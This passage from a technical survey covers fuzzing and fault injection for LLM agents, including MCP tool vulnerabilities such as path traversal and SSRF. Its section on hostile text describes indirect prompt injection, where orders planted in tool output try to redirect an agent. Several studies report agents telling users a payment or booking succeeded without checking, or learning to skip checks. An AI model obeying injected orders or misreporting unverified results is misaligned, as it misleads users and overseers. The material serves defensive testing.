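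An agent can follow a sequence that doesn't end in a vulnerability. *ChainFuzzer* reports 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 needed more than one tool. Without the repairs, it found only 96. The whole campaign took 68 hours and 120.8 million tokens.

The 302 findings probably come from fewer than 302 separate faults. Every finding ends in a tool with a dangerous operation that the tool's input could reach, and only 199 of the agents' 998 tools had one. Many findings must therefore share a tool, and fixing that tool could remove several of them. The large share of multi-tool findings partly reflects how many different sequences of tool calls end in the same tool.

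Repairing requests helps a fuzzer reach deep parts of an agent's code, but it conflicts with testing whether the agent chooses the right tools. When an agent skips a tool or copies a value wrongly, *ChainFuzzer* rewrites the request until the problem goes away. But the original trace might contain the failure that a test of tool choice is meant to find. In the example above, the agent was right to skip the lookup. If it had instead skipped the lookup after "Send Maria 50 euros on Friday" and made up an account identifier, the tester would want to keep that request unchanged. A fuzzer with both aims should therefore apply its oracle to every run before repairing the request.

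### Searching for new behaviour

A directed fuzzer needs a target, and a tester who doesn't know where the faults are may not have one. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches more broadly, much like AFL, but tracks coverage of agents' behaviours instead of code. It tests systems in which several agents work together. A language model first reads the source code and lists what each agent might do and the orders in which the agents might act. After each run, a model matches the trace against these lists. If the run covered something new, FLARE becomes more likely to choose the same starting input and kind of mutation again. If it didn't, both become less likely.

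FLARE mutates an agent's model, the randomness of the model's output or the order in which the agents act. It leaves the user's request unchanged, because changing the task would also change the correct behaviour. FLARE therefore doesn't need to update the expected behaviour, but it explores few variations in wording or meaning. A failure may also appear only with a model or setting that the developer never intended to use.

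Hui and colleagues used FLARE to test 16 small applications and found 61 failures, only five of which were crashes. Sixteen of the others involved tools: seven unhandled tool errors, five missing calls and four calls that didn't match the tool's specification. FLARE's analysis ran on GPT-4.1, and repeating the experiment with Gemini 3 Pro increased the total to 72.

It isn't clear how much of this success came from the feedback. The three fuzzers used for comparison could detect only crashes, so they would have missed the other failures even if they had triggered them. They found between two and six crashes. FLARE covered 96.9% of the possible orders of agents, compared with 87.4% for the best alternative, but its coverage of what individual agents did was hardly better, at about 91% compared with 90%. A fairer test would apply FLARE's oracle to runs chosen at random.

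A simpler option is to list the connections in a system and write a test for each. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a workflow as a graph of agents and tools, and uses a language model to write a request that tests each connection. These include tools that an agent may use, tools that it may not use, and tasks that one agent may pass to another. Including the forbidden connections is useful because a fuzzer that only rewards successful tool calls is unlikely to favor inputs that test them. But one test per connection leaves most argument values untried.

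### Testing the explanation of a failure

When a run fails, the fuzzer can use the trace to guess the cause and choose its next inputs to test that guess. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with models including GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. A language model reads the failed trace and describes the mistake, the condition that seems to have caused it and the correct action. The system then builds at least three new tasks that share the suspected cause but differ in other ways, such as the subject or file format.

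Suppose the banking assistant looks up Maria and reports the payment as scheduled, but never calls `transfer_funds`. The agent may tend to stop after a successful lookup. To test this, the next inputs could ask it to find and cancel a card, or to find and move an appointment. Stopping early on these tasks too would make that explanation more likely, but if the agent completes them, the cause may be specific to payments.

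*ProbeAgent* runs each new task three times and counts the mistake as recurring in that task if it happens at least once. It attributes the mistake to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, and to the original task if it never recurs. This is a fairly low bar for general behaviour, because a mistake can meet it even if the agent doesn't usually make it. For example, a mistake that occurs in 30% of runs has about a 66% chance of appearing at least once in three runs, and so about a 73% chance of recurring in at least two of three tasks.

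New tasks can also be faulty, so Huang and colleagues accept one only if a reference solution passes it, an agent that does nothing fails it, and a separate model finds no missing requirements or shortcuts. Their experiments covered 22 combinations of models and agent software and produced 1,244 explained failures, which the system grouped under 536 descriptions. Human reviewers agreed with 90% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones, so the descriptions were usually specific enough to distinguish one mistake from another.

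## Fuzzing tool arguments without the model

A harness can also leave the model out and send its own arguments straight to a tool, for example in an MCP `tools/call` message. *ToFu*, a fuzzer for MCP tools published in October 2026, makes about 45 such calls per second, or more than 2,500 a minute. Li and colleagues' fuzzer, which runs the whole agent, completed at most about 14 runs a minute. *ToFu* uses a language model only twice per tool, before the fuzzing starts. A full run on 1,500 or so tools therefore takes roughly 3,000 model calls, while ToolFuzz made 21,614 on the same servers.

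A tester can also repeat a failed call exactly if the harness first restores the tool's files and data. Any failure is a fault in the tool, even if the argument was bad, because Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all tool inputs. It gives a date in the wrong format and an out-of-range value as examples of errors that a tool should report back.

### From a description to a test

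Suppose the bank's assistant has another tool, `read_statement(path)`, with the description "Reads a statement from the folder /bank/statements". The schema requires only that `path` is a string. *ToFu* would test this tool in six steps:

1. It reads the tool's name, description and schema.
2. A language model (GPT-4.1, from 2025) chooses suitable checks from a fixed list of 74, which the paper calls sanitizers. It chooses three per tool on average. A file path and a web address are both strings, but a path may have to stay inside a folder, while an address shouldn't lead to a private machine on the bank's network.
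3. For many of these checks, the model also sets a rule for bad values. The tool may have to return an error, it may return something harmless such as an empty list, or it may accept the value. A text-search tool, for example, can safely accept a string that looks like a path.
4. The model writes about 11 starting calls, adapting known bad values to the tool's schema.
5. Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, varies these calls and keeps the ones that reach new code.
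6. *ToFu* records what the tool does with files, processes and the network, and fixed code decides whether it broke a rule.

No model judges the results, but a mistake in step 2 or 3 affects every later verdict on that tool.

Atheris produces bytes, whereas `transfer_funds` needs two strings and a number. Atheris's page on PyPI, the Python package index, describes a decoder for this purpose called FuzzedDataProvider. A harness for `transfer_funds` could use it like this:

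```
def decode_transfer(data):
    fdp = atheris.FuzzedDataProvider(data)
    return {
        "account_id": fdp.ConsumeUnicodeNoSurrogates(16),
        "amount": fdp.ConsumeIntInRange(-1000, 1000),
        "date": fdp.ConsumeUnicodeNoSurrogates(10),
    }
```

The decoder gives the three arguments the right names and types, whatever bytes Atheris supplies. *Atheris*, a guide from the software security company Trail of Bits, recommends this decoder over cutting up the bytes by hand, which would let a change to one argument shift all the later ones. The guide also advises keeping randomness and the clock out of the harness so that the same bytes always produce the same call.

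A programmer had to write the earlier payment generator, but *ToFu* builds its decoder from the tool's schema. The decoder fills in lists and nested objects, and if the schema allows only certain values, it picks one of those.

### When a successful call is a failure

Suppose `read_statement` checks only that the path begins with `/bank/statements`. It rejects `/bank/payroll/may.csv` but accepts `/bank/statements-archive/2019.pdf`, which begins with the same characters. The tool returns the file's contents without crashing, and the arguments fit the schema, but the file is outside the folder named in the tool's description.

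For tools written in Python, *ToFu* puts hooks on functions such as `open` to record every file the tool opens. The check converts the paths of the file and the permitted folder to full paths, following any links, then finds the relative path from the folder to the file. Here that path is `../statements-archive/2019.pdf`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file is outside the permitted folder and the call counts as a failure.

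Anthropic's own Filesystem server for MCP had this flaw. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* gives the example of a user who allows access only to `/mnt/finance/data` but unknowingly exposes `/mnt/finance/data-archived` too. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw as fixed in versions 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01. A standard list of bad paths could easily miss such a flaw, because it appears only if the fuzzer tries a folder whose name begins with the permitted folder's name.

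*ToFu* has no hooks for tools written in JavaScript, so it mostly relies on their replies. It counts it as a failure when a tool reports success on a value it should reject. One such tool takes screenshots of web pages. When *ToFu* gave it the address of a file on the server's own disk, the tool returned a picture of the file and reported success. The address was valid, and only the word "webpage" in the description ruled it out.

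### What ToFu found

The evaluation covered 273 MCP servers, with 60 seconds of fuzzing per tool. *ToFu* extracted 3,405 tools from their source code, but a full run called only about 1,500 of them. *ToFu* selected the servers from a pool of 1,404, keeping those with at least one tool that worked without a login or an outside service. The results therefore provide little evidence about tools that need an account, as most banking tools would.

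*ToFu* reported 508 candidate bugs. Manual review rejected 103 as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates, leaving 253 bugs in 118 servers:

| Type of bug | What the tool does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | Returns part of the caller's text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Path traversal | Reads or writes a file outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Log injection | Copies line breaks from the caller's text into a log, so that a caller can fake an entry | 58 |
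| Server-side request forgery | Connects to an address that it should refuse, such as a private one | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | Reads a sensitive file and sends its contents out | 5 |
| Command injection | Runs part of an argument as a system command | 3 |
| Leftover file | Leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the bugs, and many of these may do little harm. Unsafe text matters mainly if a browser or another program later interprets it, and *ToFu* rates log injection as low impact when the log is used only for debugging. The other types, apart from the leftover file, account for 79 bugs.

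The evidence also varies in strength. For 326 of the 508 candidates, *ToFu* detected the dangerous operation itself or found the unsafe text in the reply. For the other 182, the only evidence was that the tool had accepted a value it should have rejected.

The 253 bugs come from several campaigns, including 24-hour runs on 34 of the servers. A single 60-second run per tool wouldn't have found them all, since 22 appeared only in the 24-hour runs. On these 34 servers, about a fifth of the bugs took more than a minute to appear, so longer runs on the other 239 servers would probably find more. Failure to reach a tool's main code limits the results more than run time does. Among the servers that other analyzers flagged and *ToFu* didn't, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before that code ran.

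Direct fuzzing actually runs the tools. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its folder, and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened. *ToFu* ran each fuzzer in a sandbox, which limits what a program can change on the computer. A bank would also need to test on a copy of its system with made-up accounts.

### Which parts of ToFu mattered

*ToFu* repeated the 60-second campaign with parts removed. These counts are candidates without manual review:

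| Version | All candidates | Path traversal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (average of three runs) | 430 | 101 |
| Starting calls from fixed rules instead of a model | 396 | 91 |
| Only the 11 checks that always run | 311 | 0 |
| Both of these changes | 293 | 0 |
| No starting calls | 244 | 1 |

Without starting calls, the fuzzer found almost no path traversal, because mutation seldom produces a dangerous path within a minute, even with coverage to guide it. Starting calls written by fixed rules worked nearly as well as those written by a model, so most of the benefit comes from the stored collection of bad values. No version ran the starting calls without mutating them, so it is unclear how much the coverage-guided search adds.

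The third row shows that the checks matter, but not that a language model has to choose them. Only the 11 permanent checks were left, and none of them tests for path traversal. *ToFu*'s code already restricts some path checks to arguments with names like "path", "file" or "dir". A fairer comparison would use simple rules like this to choose all the checks.

Running all 74 checks on every tool isn't a good alternative. It more than doubled the number of reports, and on tools that the complete version hadn't flagged, over 90% of the reports were false. However, it found 13 real bugs that the complete version had missed. Five were in a JavaScript server where the model had chosen a check that works only in Python.

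### Comparing ToFu with other analyzers

*ToFu* ran five other analyzers on the same 273 servers:

| Analyzer | What it looks for | Servers flagged | Also flagged by *ToFu* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToFu* | Tools that accept or mishandle unsafe values | 118 | – |
| ToolFuzz | Errors when an agent uses the tool | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP | Paths in the code from an argument to a dangerous operation | 48 | 36 |
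| Cisco MCP Scanner | Suspicious descriptions, and code that doesn't match them | 46 | 23 |
| CodeQL | Known patterns of unsafe code | 95 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anything the model considers unsafe | 119 | 71 |

These counts don't rank the tools, and *ToFu* doesn't present them as a ranking. ToolFuzz looks for gaps in documentation, so it can flag a tool whose code is secure. Many of CodeQL's warnings concern code that no tool argument affects, such as disabled certificate checks. Only *ToFu*'s count was fully reviewed by hand. The comparison also used only servers that *ToFu* could run, whereas CodeQL and the Cisco scanner can analyze code that won't start.

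Even analyzers with similar aims find different flaws. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their analyzer, SCAN-MCP, with several others on 100 servers and checked the reports by hand. SCAN-MCP and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard together found 148 confirmed flaws in single tools, but only 27 appeared in both sets of results. A server that passes one analyzer may therefore have flaws that another would find.

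### Limits of testing one tool at a time

*ToFu* calls one tool at a time, so it misses flaws that need several tools. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 flaws that depended on a sequence of tools, like those that *ChainFuzzer* looks for. When they called only the last tool in each sequence, they couldn't reproduce any of them.

Removing sessions from MCP makes this problem harder to avoid. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier that later calls must include. A fuzzer that makes up an identifier will get only an error. To reach the code that handles valid identifiers, the fuzzer has to create a basket first and pass on the real identifier.

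Checks based on descriptions also depend on the descriptions being right. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that the description didn't match the code in 9.93% of tools, and that 35% of 2,214 servers had at least one such tool. When `read_statement` opens an archived statement, the bank may decide that the code is correct and the description is out of date. Descriptions can also change after the fuzzer has read them. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which also sends prepared arguments straight to tools, requests the list of tools twice, 30 seconds apart, to detect unannounced changes.

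*ToFu*'s checks also cover security much better than correctness. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) describes tools that log an operation as successful when it had no effect, and tools whose path checks are too strict. *ToFu* would probably miss both. It doesn't check that a payment took place. It also treats an error as a proper rejection, so a version of `read_statement` that refused every file would pass its path check.

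### Tool faults and model faults

A tool can work perfectly while the agent uses it wrongly. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a classification with four groups of failures: choosing the wrong tool, leaving out or inventing arguments, errors while the tool runs, and misreading the result. Direct fuzzing can find only errors while the tool runs. With the banking assistant, faults could divide like this when the user asks to send Maria 50 euros:

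| Amount in the call | What `transfer_funds` does | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Reports the payment as scheduled, but schedules nothing | Tool |
| 500 | Schedules 500 euros | Model |
| −50 | Takes 50 euros from Maria's account | Model and tool |
| −50 | Returns an error, after which the model corrects the amount | Model, but without harm |

A direct test could find the tool's fault in the first and third rows if its oracle checked the bank's records. It couldn't find the error in the second row, because 500 euros is a valid payment and is wrong only given the user's request.

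Testing the tool separately from the model also helps when a test of the whole agent fails. The tester can take the call from the trace, restore the bank's data and resend the call without the model. If the call matches the request and the payment still goes wrong, the tool is at fault. If the tool does what the call specifies, the tester should look at how the model chose the call.

### Taking a finding back to the agent

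Direct fuzzing doesn't show whether an agent would ever send the arguments that exposed a bug. *ToFu* treats every argument that fits the schema as possible and leaves this question for a separate test. An ordinary request may be enough to trigger some bugs. If a customer writes "Open my 2019 statement from the archive", the assistant could easily call `read_statement` with the archive path from the earlier example.

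*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) automates this second test for security flaws, but it starts from an analysis of the source code instead of a fuzzing result. The system first identifies which tool contains the suspicious code. A language model then writes requests in everyday language, and an agent runs them on a copy of the server that records how far each value gets. Like AgentFuzz, the system then changes either the purpose of the request or the value in it, depending on how far the run got. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 code repositories and confirmed 106 new vulnerabilities this way.

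VIPER-MCP's code analysis flagged 48 of *ToFu*'s 273 servers, and its agent confirmed a flaw in 11. Four of those 11 confirmations involved tools meant to run code or commands, so the agent had only used them as intended. The oracle must therefore account for a tool's purpose in this second test too.

The 37 servers without a confirmed flaw aren't necessarily safe. On one of them, both the code analysis and *ToFu* found that a tool would connect to any address, but VIPER-MCP's agent tried only a harmless public address. A different request or model might have led to a different call. The developer can fix the tool without waiting for an agent to trigger the bug, then rerun the direct test in a minute to check the fix.

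## Altering what the tools return

Even a well-tested tool sometimes fails, for example when a connection drops or a database is out of date. Fault injection alters the responses to an agent's tool calls to test how the agent handles such failures. Waiting for real failures would be impractical because many are rare, depend on timing or are unsafe to reproduce on a live system (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026).

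### From timeouts to hostile text

The table lists six alterations, roughly from the easiest to notice to the hardest:

| Alteration | Example with the banking assistant | What a careful agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or error | `transfer_funds` doesn't reply | Find out whether the payment went through before trying again |
| Missing or malformed field | `find_contact` returns Maria's name but no `account_id` | Repeat the lookup or report the problem |
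| Stale data | `find_contact` returns an account that Maria has since closed | Look for a date on the record or a newer source |
| Plausible wrong value | `find_contact` returns AC-2014 instead of AC-2041 | Compare it with an earlier payment to Maria |
| False report of success | `transfer_funds` reports a payment that never happened | Check the account before telling the user |
| Instructions in the returned text | A note on Maria's contact entry contains orders addressed to the agent | Treat the note as data and carry on with the user's task |

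Middleware, which is software that sits between the agent and its tools, can apply all of these without changes to either. Here is a simple version with three of the faults:

```
def call_tool(name, args, fault):
    if fault == "false_success":
        return {"status": "completed"}
    result = tools[name](**args)
    if fault == "lost_reply":
        raise TimeoutError()
    if fault == "wrong_value":
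        result["account_id"] = "AC-2014"
    return result
```

The bank never receives the call with `false_success`, while with `lost_reply` it makes the payment but the agent gets a timeout. The harness should log the real result next to the altered one so that the oracle has a record of what happened.

Dropping a tool's reply tests whether the agent will repeat an action that already succeeded, such as a payment. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) gave a small Gemini model two simulated office tasks. At the highest fault level, the agent with simple retries repeated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. Both figures fell to 20% when the middleware checked whether the original call had worked before retrying. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The check can also fail, because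 a read straight after a write can return old data.

The bank can also give every payment a fixed identifier and refuse to carry out the same payment twice. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this kind of protection by interrupting actions and then repeating them. Simpler set-ups produced a duplicate effect in 117 of 200 cases, and the full set of safeguards produced none. When Xu kept the identifiers but removed the step that checks the target system for what happened, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome of the action was unclear in all 100 cases where the crash came just after it. Without that step, the bank wouldn't pay Maria twice, but the agent couldn't tell the user whether she had received the money.

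Hostile instructions need a different test. Anyone who can write text that the agent later reads, for example by emailing the user, can try to give the agent orders, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Checks for faulty data won't detect the problem, because the tool works correctly and its response matches the database. A tester can insert an order for a harmless action that the user never requested, then look for that action in the trace. Tests with accidental errors don't show how often an agent would obey such orders, partly because an attacker can keep changing the wording until the agent obeys.

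### ChaosLLM

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) presents an early design for such middleware. The middleware wraps the function that runs each tool, so neither the agent nor the tool needs new code. It can make a tool unreachable, slow or unresponsive, or change the tool's output. The changed output is either obvious nonsense or a slightly wrong value, such as a number with a small random offset.

Iannillo tried the five faults on five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, with three OpenAI models and three repetitions. That makes 225 runs, 45 for each fault:

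| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer without warning | Timeout | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable tool | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow tool | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unresponsive tool | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Obviously wrong output | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong output | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

The agents usually rejected nonsensical tool output and worked out the answer themselves, but more than half the runs with slightly wrong output ended in a wrong answer. Some of the apparent robustness comes from the easy tasks. In every run that gave a correct answer despite an unresponsive tool, the agent had never called that tool. A banking assistant can't do without its tools, because it can't work out Maria's account number by reasoning.

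### Silent errors in newer models

Newer models still have trouble with silent errors. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares visible errors with silent ones, in which a tool returns a well-formed but wrong response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks without faults and 49% when a tool returned an error on its first call. It completed only 6% when the first call returned a wrong value, although a second call would have returned the right one. A prompt warning that tools might fail raised completion with visible errors to 75.5%, so the model could evidently recover when it had a reason to retry. The same prompt raised completion with silent errors only to 28%.

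*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen et al., ICML 2026) tested 24 models on customer-service tasks, everyday errands and search questions. Its fault types came from logs of real interactions, and those affecting tools were failed calls, incomplete results, wrong facts, misleading text and irrelevant text. A language model wrote the altered responses, using a prompt tuned to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent while leaving the task solvable.

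With these altered responses, GPT-5.2's success rate on τ²-bench fell from 81% to 61%. Unclear or contradictory user requests reduced it only to 72%. The average drop across models and benchmarks was 20.8%, apparently relative to the original score. Because the prompt was designed to do damage, these results don't estimate how much ordinary faults would reduce performance. The main results also combine all five kinds of tool fault, so they give no separate rate for misleading text.

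Failed calls did the most harm in *AgentNoiseBench*, but silent errors did more harm than failed calls in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. The two designs differ in too many ways to explain the difference with confidence. The reason may be that the rule about keeping tasks solvable left more correct information in the responses.

An agent may also have the right answer already and still prefer the tool's. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code for arithmetic. They took correct responses and changed only the part that held the answer. For example, a search for the German chancellor might name a former one. The table shows how often the models passed on such errors, first overall and then for questions that they had answered correctly without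 the tool:

| Tool | All questions | Questions answered correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Trusting a search result over memory is often sensible, since the chancellor may have changed after the model's training. But when the results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11", the models still repeated it 12.6% of the time. The arithmetic errors are harder to justify, because sums don't go out of date and the models got 85% of them right without help. Six of the models repeated wrong sums 40.2% of the time when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same sums. The two conditions also differed in which tools the models could use, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap.

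When the models passed on a search or arithmetic error, they warned the user in only 4.2% of final answers. Yet two Qwen reasoning models had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of their arithmetic errors, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. In a smaller test of web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated about half the plausible errors. Telling six models to verify conflicting results reduced search errors from 75.4% to 70.0% and arithmetic errors from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

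### A transfer that never happened

Suppose the user writes "Send Maria 50 euros today". The assistant can also call `get_balance()`, and the account holds 400 euros. The middleware intercepts `transfer_funds`, returns `{"status": "completed"}` and never passes the call to the bank. Here are two agents that both check the balance, but at different times:

| Step | Agent that checks before confirming | Agent that checks afterwards |
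|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_balance` returns 400 | `get_balance` returns 400 |
| 2 | `transfer_funds` returns "completed" | `transfer_funds` returns "completed" |
| 3 | `get_balance` returns 400 | It tells the user that the payment went through |
| 4 | It tells the user that the payment may have failed | `get_balance` returns 400 |

The agent that checks afterwards makes a false claim, but it had no evidence against the claim at the time. Its finished trace contains both the claim and the balance that refutes it, so a careless reader could conclude that the agent ignored the balance. That would be true of an agent that saw the 400 euros at step 3 and still confirmed the payment at step 4.

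The check must also be able to reveal the fault. Without the balance from step 1, the agent couldn't tell from a balance of 400 euros whether the payment had gone through. If the payment were for Friday, an unchanged balance today would be correct, so the agent would need to check a list of scheduled payments instead. Even a payment for today might take a minute to appear, so the agent shouldn't send it again straight away.

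Checking the result of a tool call can make a large difference to whether an agent succeeds. In one experiment in *Experience Rot* (2026), agents had out-of-date experience of a tool and often called it in the old way. When they did, 94 of the 97 runs in which the agent read the result back succeeded, while 183 of the 184 runs without this check failed. The agents decided for themselves whether to check, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but reading the result back gave them a chance to notice and fix the problem.

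Agents can also learn not to check whether a tool call succeeded. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) prints a lesson that an agent stored after earlier file-handling tasks, which was to trust clear success messages and skip further checks because those checks waste steps. This works while the tools are reliable, but it would make the agent miss a false report of success.

### Evidence the agent could have seen

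*SSCBench*, published in October 2026, measures the difference between these two banking agents. It uses τ-bench's retail and airline environments and four kinds of fault:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Where it can find contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | A flight booking with an earlier return date | In the same response, which still shows the outbound flight |
| PaySource | A payment method in the wrong category | In the same response, which still shows the method's identifier |
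| ItemOption | An ordered item with the wrong product option | In the product record, which it may have to look up |
| WriteEffect | A report that a booking has changed, although it hasn't | In the booking, if it reads it again |

The benchmark has 30 cases of each kind. A case qualifies only if normal tool calls could reveal the contradiction before the agent first uses the false fact. The five agent configurations ran on DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each configuration attempted a case only after solving the same task without the fault. The first three models repeated their cases, which brought the total to 1,191 runs. The main results use one run per case and model.

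In every qualifying case, the agent could have obtained the evidence, but it may not have done so. *SSCBench* therefore searches each trace for the step where the evidence arrived and the step where the agent first used the fact, for example in a message to the user. A run "adopts" the fault if the agent treats the false fact as true.

For false reports of success, the WriteEffect fault, the published figures break down like this:

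| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents believed a false success message in 101 of 141 runs (72%). They eventually saw contradicting evidence in 44 of those runs, but saw it before using the false report in only 17. Agents can therefore be said to have ignored evidence in at most 17 runs, or 30% of the 57 in which the evidence arrived in time. At least 13 of those 17 runs came from DeepSeek Flash, so the 30% rate mostly reflects one model.

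In the other 84 runs, the agent failed to check in time, which is a different problem and needs a different remedy. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs and never read the booking again before using the report, so its results can't show how it would have treated the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna read the booking in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault only once. In a separate comparison of 115 pairs of runs, removing a small interface cue to read the booking again raised adoption from 76 runs to all 115.

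Agents that saw the evidence late usually accepted it. In 26 of the 27 late runs, the agent no longer stood by the false report at the end. In another 17 runs, the agent saw the evidence in time but adopted the fault anyway, and in 14 of those it still stood by the false report at the end. But a late correction may not undo the harm if the user has already told Maria that the money is on its way.

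The strongest sign that the model overlooked evidence comes from faults returned alongside information that contradicted them. All 149 ReturnDate runs adopted the false date, although the outbound flight in the same response showed that it couldn't be right. In PaySource, 89 of 150 runs adopted the false fact. A trace can show that the evidence was in the model's input but not whether the model registered it, so it is safer to say that the model "had the evidence and used the false fact anyway" than that it "ignored" the evidence.

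Soni distinguishes agents that skip a tool from agents that disregard its result, and *SSCBench* adds the step at which an agent first relies on a false fact. Finding that step automatically is difficult. The most accurate method tested identified the exact step in only 51% of the runs in which the agent adopted a false fact, so a tester would have to read many traces by hand.

### Real faults and undetectable ones

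Fault injection is only useful if the faults could really happen. Some engineers deliberately cause failures in running services, a practice that Gupta traces to Netflix. They follow a rule that each fault should be based on real events, according to *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020).

Real software sometimes reports success falsely. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 commands that normally ask the user a question, but closed the input so that nobody could answer. Eighteen of them reported success without doing what they were asked. For instance, `rm -i`, which asks before deleting files, left the files in place. Seven of the eight agent harnesses they tested also close the input when no terminal is attached. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) reports that a control system in a physics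 laboratory accepted a command and then discarded it, so the caller believed that a power supply was on when it was off.

Missing data may be more common than poor error handling or false success. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific tools. They recorded 38 problems with missing data or fields, and only four with poor error handling or false success. They describe the sample as illustrative, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, a fuzzer should probably include incomplete results, such as the first 1,000 records out of 10,000 with no sign that the rest are missing. Faults should also vary in length. ChaosLLM's faults last for the whole run, but Iannillo notes that most failures in real services are brief.

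Some realistic faults are impossible for any agent to detect. If `find_contact` returns AC-2014 and the assistant has no other source for Maria's account, even a perfect agent will pay the wrong person. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) gives an example from mapping software, where a program can set the angle of a symbol but has no function to read it back, so an agent that sets the angle can't directly check its work. The tester may have evidence that the agent doesn't, such as the middleware's log, but it would be unfair to judge the agent by that evidence.

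*SSCBench* leaves such cases out, and *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) also injects only faults the agent can recover from. This makes it fairer to blame the agent for a failure, but it leaves the damage that undetectable faults can do unmeasured. A tester can include both kinds of fault and record which tool call, if any, would expose each one. If no call would, the tools need to change. For example, if `transfer_funds` returned the account holder's name before sending the money, the agent could see that AC-2014 doesn't belong to Maria.

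## Regenerating a test run from a random seed

When a fuzzer finds a failure in case 417 of a campaign, the tester will want to rerun that case, often after changing the agent. A random seed can reproduce the fuzzer's choices but not the bank's records, the date or the model's responses, so the tester has to save those separately or hold them constant.

### From one number to a sequence

A pseudorandom generator stores a number called its state. Each time the fuzzer calls the generator, it applies a fixed formula to get the next state and returns a number based on that state. The random seed sets the first state and nothing else enters the calculation, so the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers.

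Here is a toy generator with only 16 possible states:

next state = (5 × state + 3) mod 16

"Mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. With 7 as the seed, the sequence begins 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9. These numbers alternate between even and odd, so a fuzzer that chose between two options by checking whether each number was even or odd would alternate too. Real generators have a far larger state and scramble it before returning a number. NumPy's *Upgrading PCG64* describes PCG64, a generator in this numerical library for Python. PCG64 multiplies its 128-bit state by a constant at each step, and a second function mixes the state into a 64-bit number.

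The fuzzer can turn these numbers into choices by taking remainders, as in the earlier payment generator. Suppose each banking case takes two numbers from the toy sequence, one for the name (Maria, Jonas or Aisha) and one for the amount (10 to 90 euros). A developer then adds a payment reference to every request that pays Jonas, which takes a third number:

| Case | Numbers before | Payment before | Numbers after | Payment after |
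|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 1 | 20 euros to Maria | 6, 1 | 20 euros to Maria |
| 2 | 8, 11 | 30 euros to Aisha | 8, 11 | 30 euros to Aisha |
| 3 | 10, 5 | 60 euros to Jonas | 10, 5, 12 | 60 euros to Jonas, with a reference |
| 4 | 12, 15 | 70 euros to Maria | 15, 14 | 60 euros to Maria |
| 5 | 14, 9 | 10 euros to Aisha | 9, 0 | 10 euros to Maria |

The change was meant to affect only case 3, but it also altered cases 4 and 5 and would alter nearly every later case. *property testing like afl*, a post on the software blog Made of Bugs, warns that adding one branch to a generator can make unrelated tests fail because they now receive different inputs.

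The sequence can shift even if nobody edits the code. If a language model rejects a rewording, the fuzzer may draw another random number to choose a replacement. The model might accept the same rewording the next day, and every later case would be different.

### A separate seed for each case

The remedy is to give each case its own random sequence. This sketch of a fuzzer for the banking assistant computes a seed from the case number, the generator's version and a master seed for the whole campaign:

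```
MASTER_SEED, VERSION = 715517, 3
REQUEST, FAULT = 0, 1
TOOL_ID = {"find_contact": 0, "transfer_funds": 1}

def stream(*key):
    return Generator(PCG64([*key, VERSION, MASTER_SEED]))

def pick(rng, options):
    return options[rng.integers(len(options))]

def make_case(case):
    rng = stream(case, REQUEST)
    intent = {
        "name": pick(rng, ["Maria", "Jonas", "Aisha"]),
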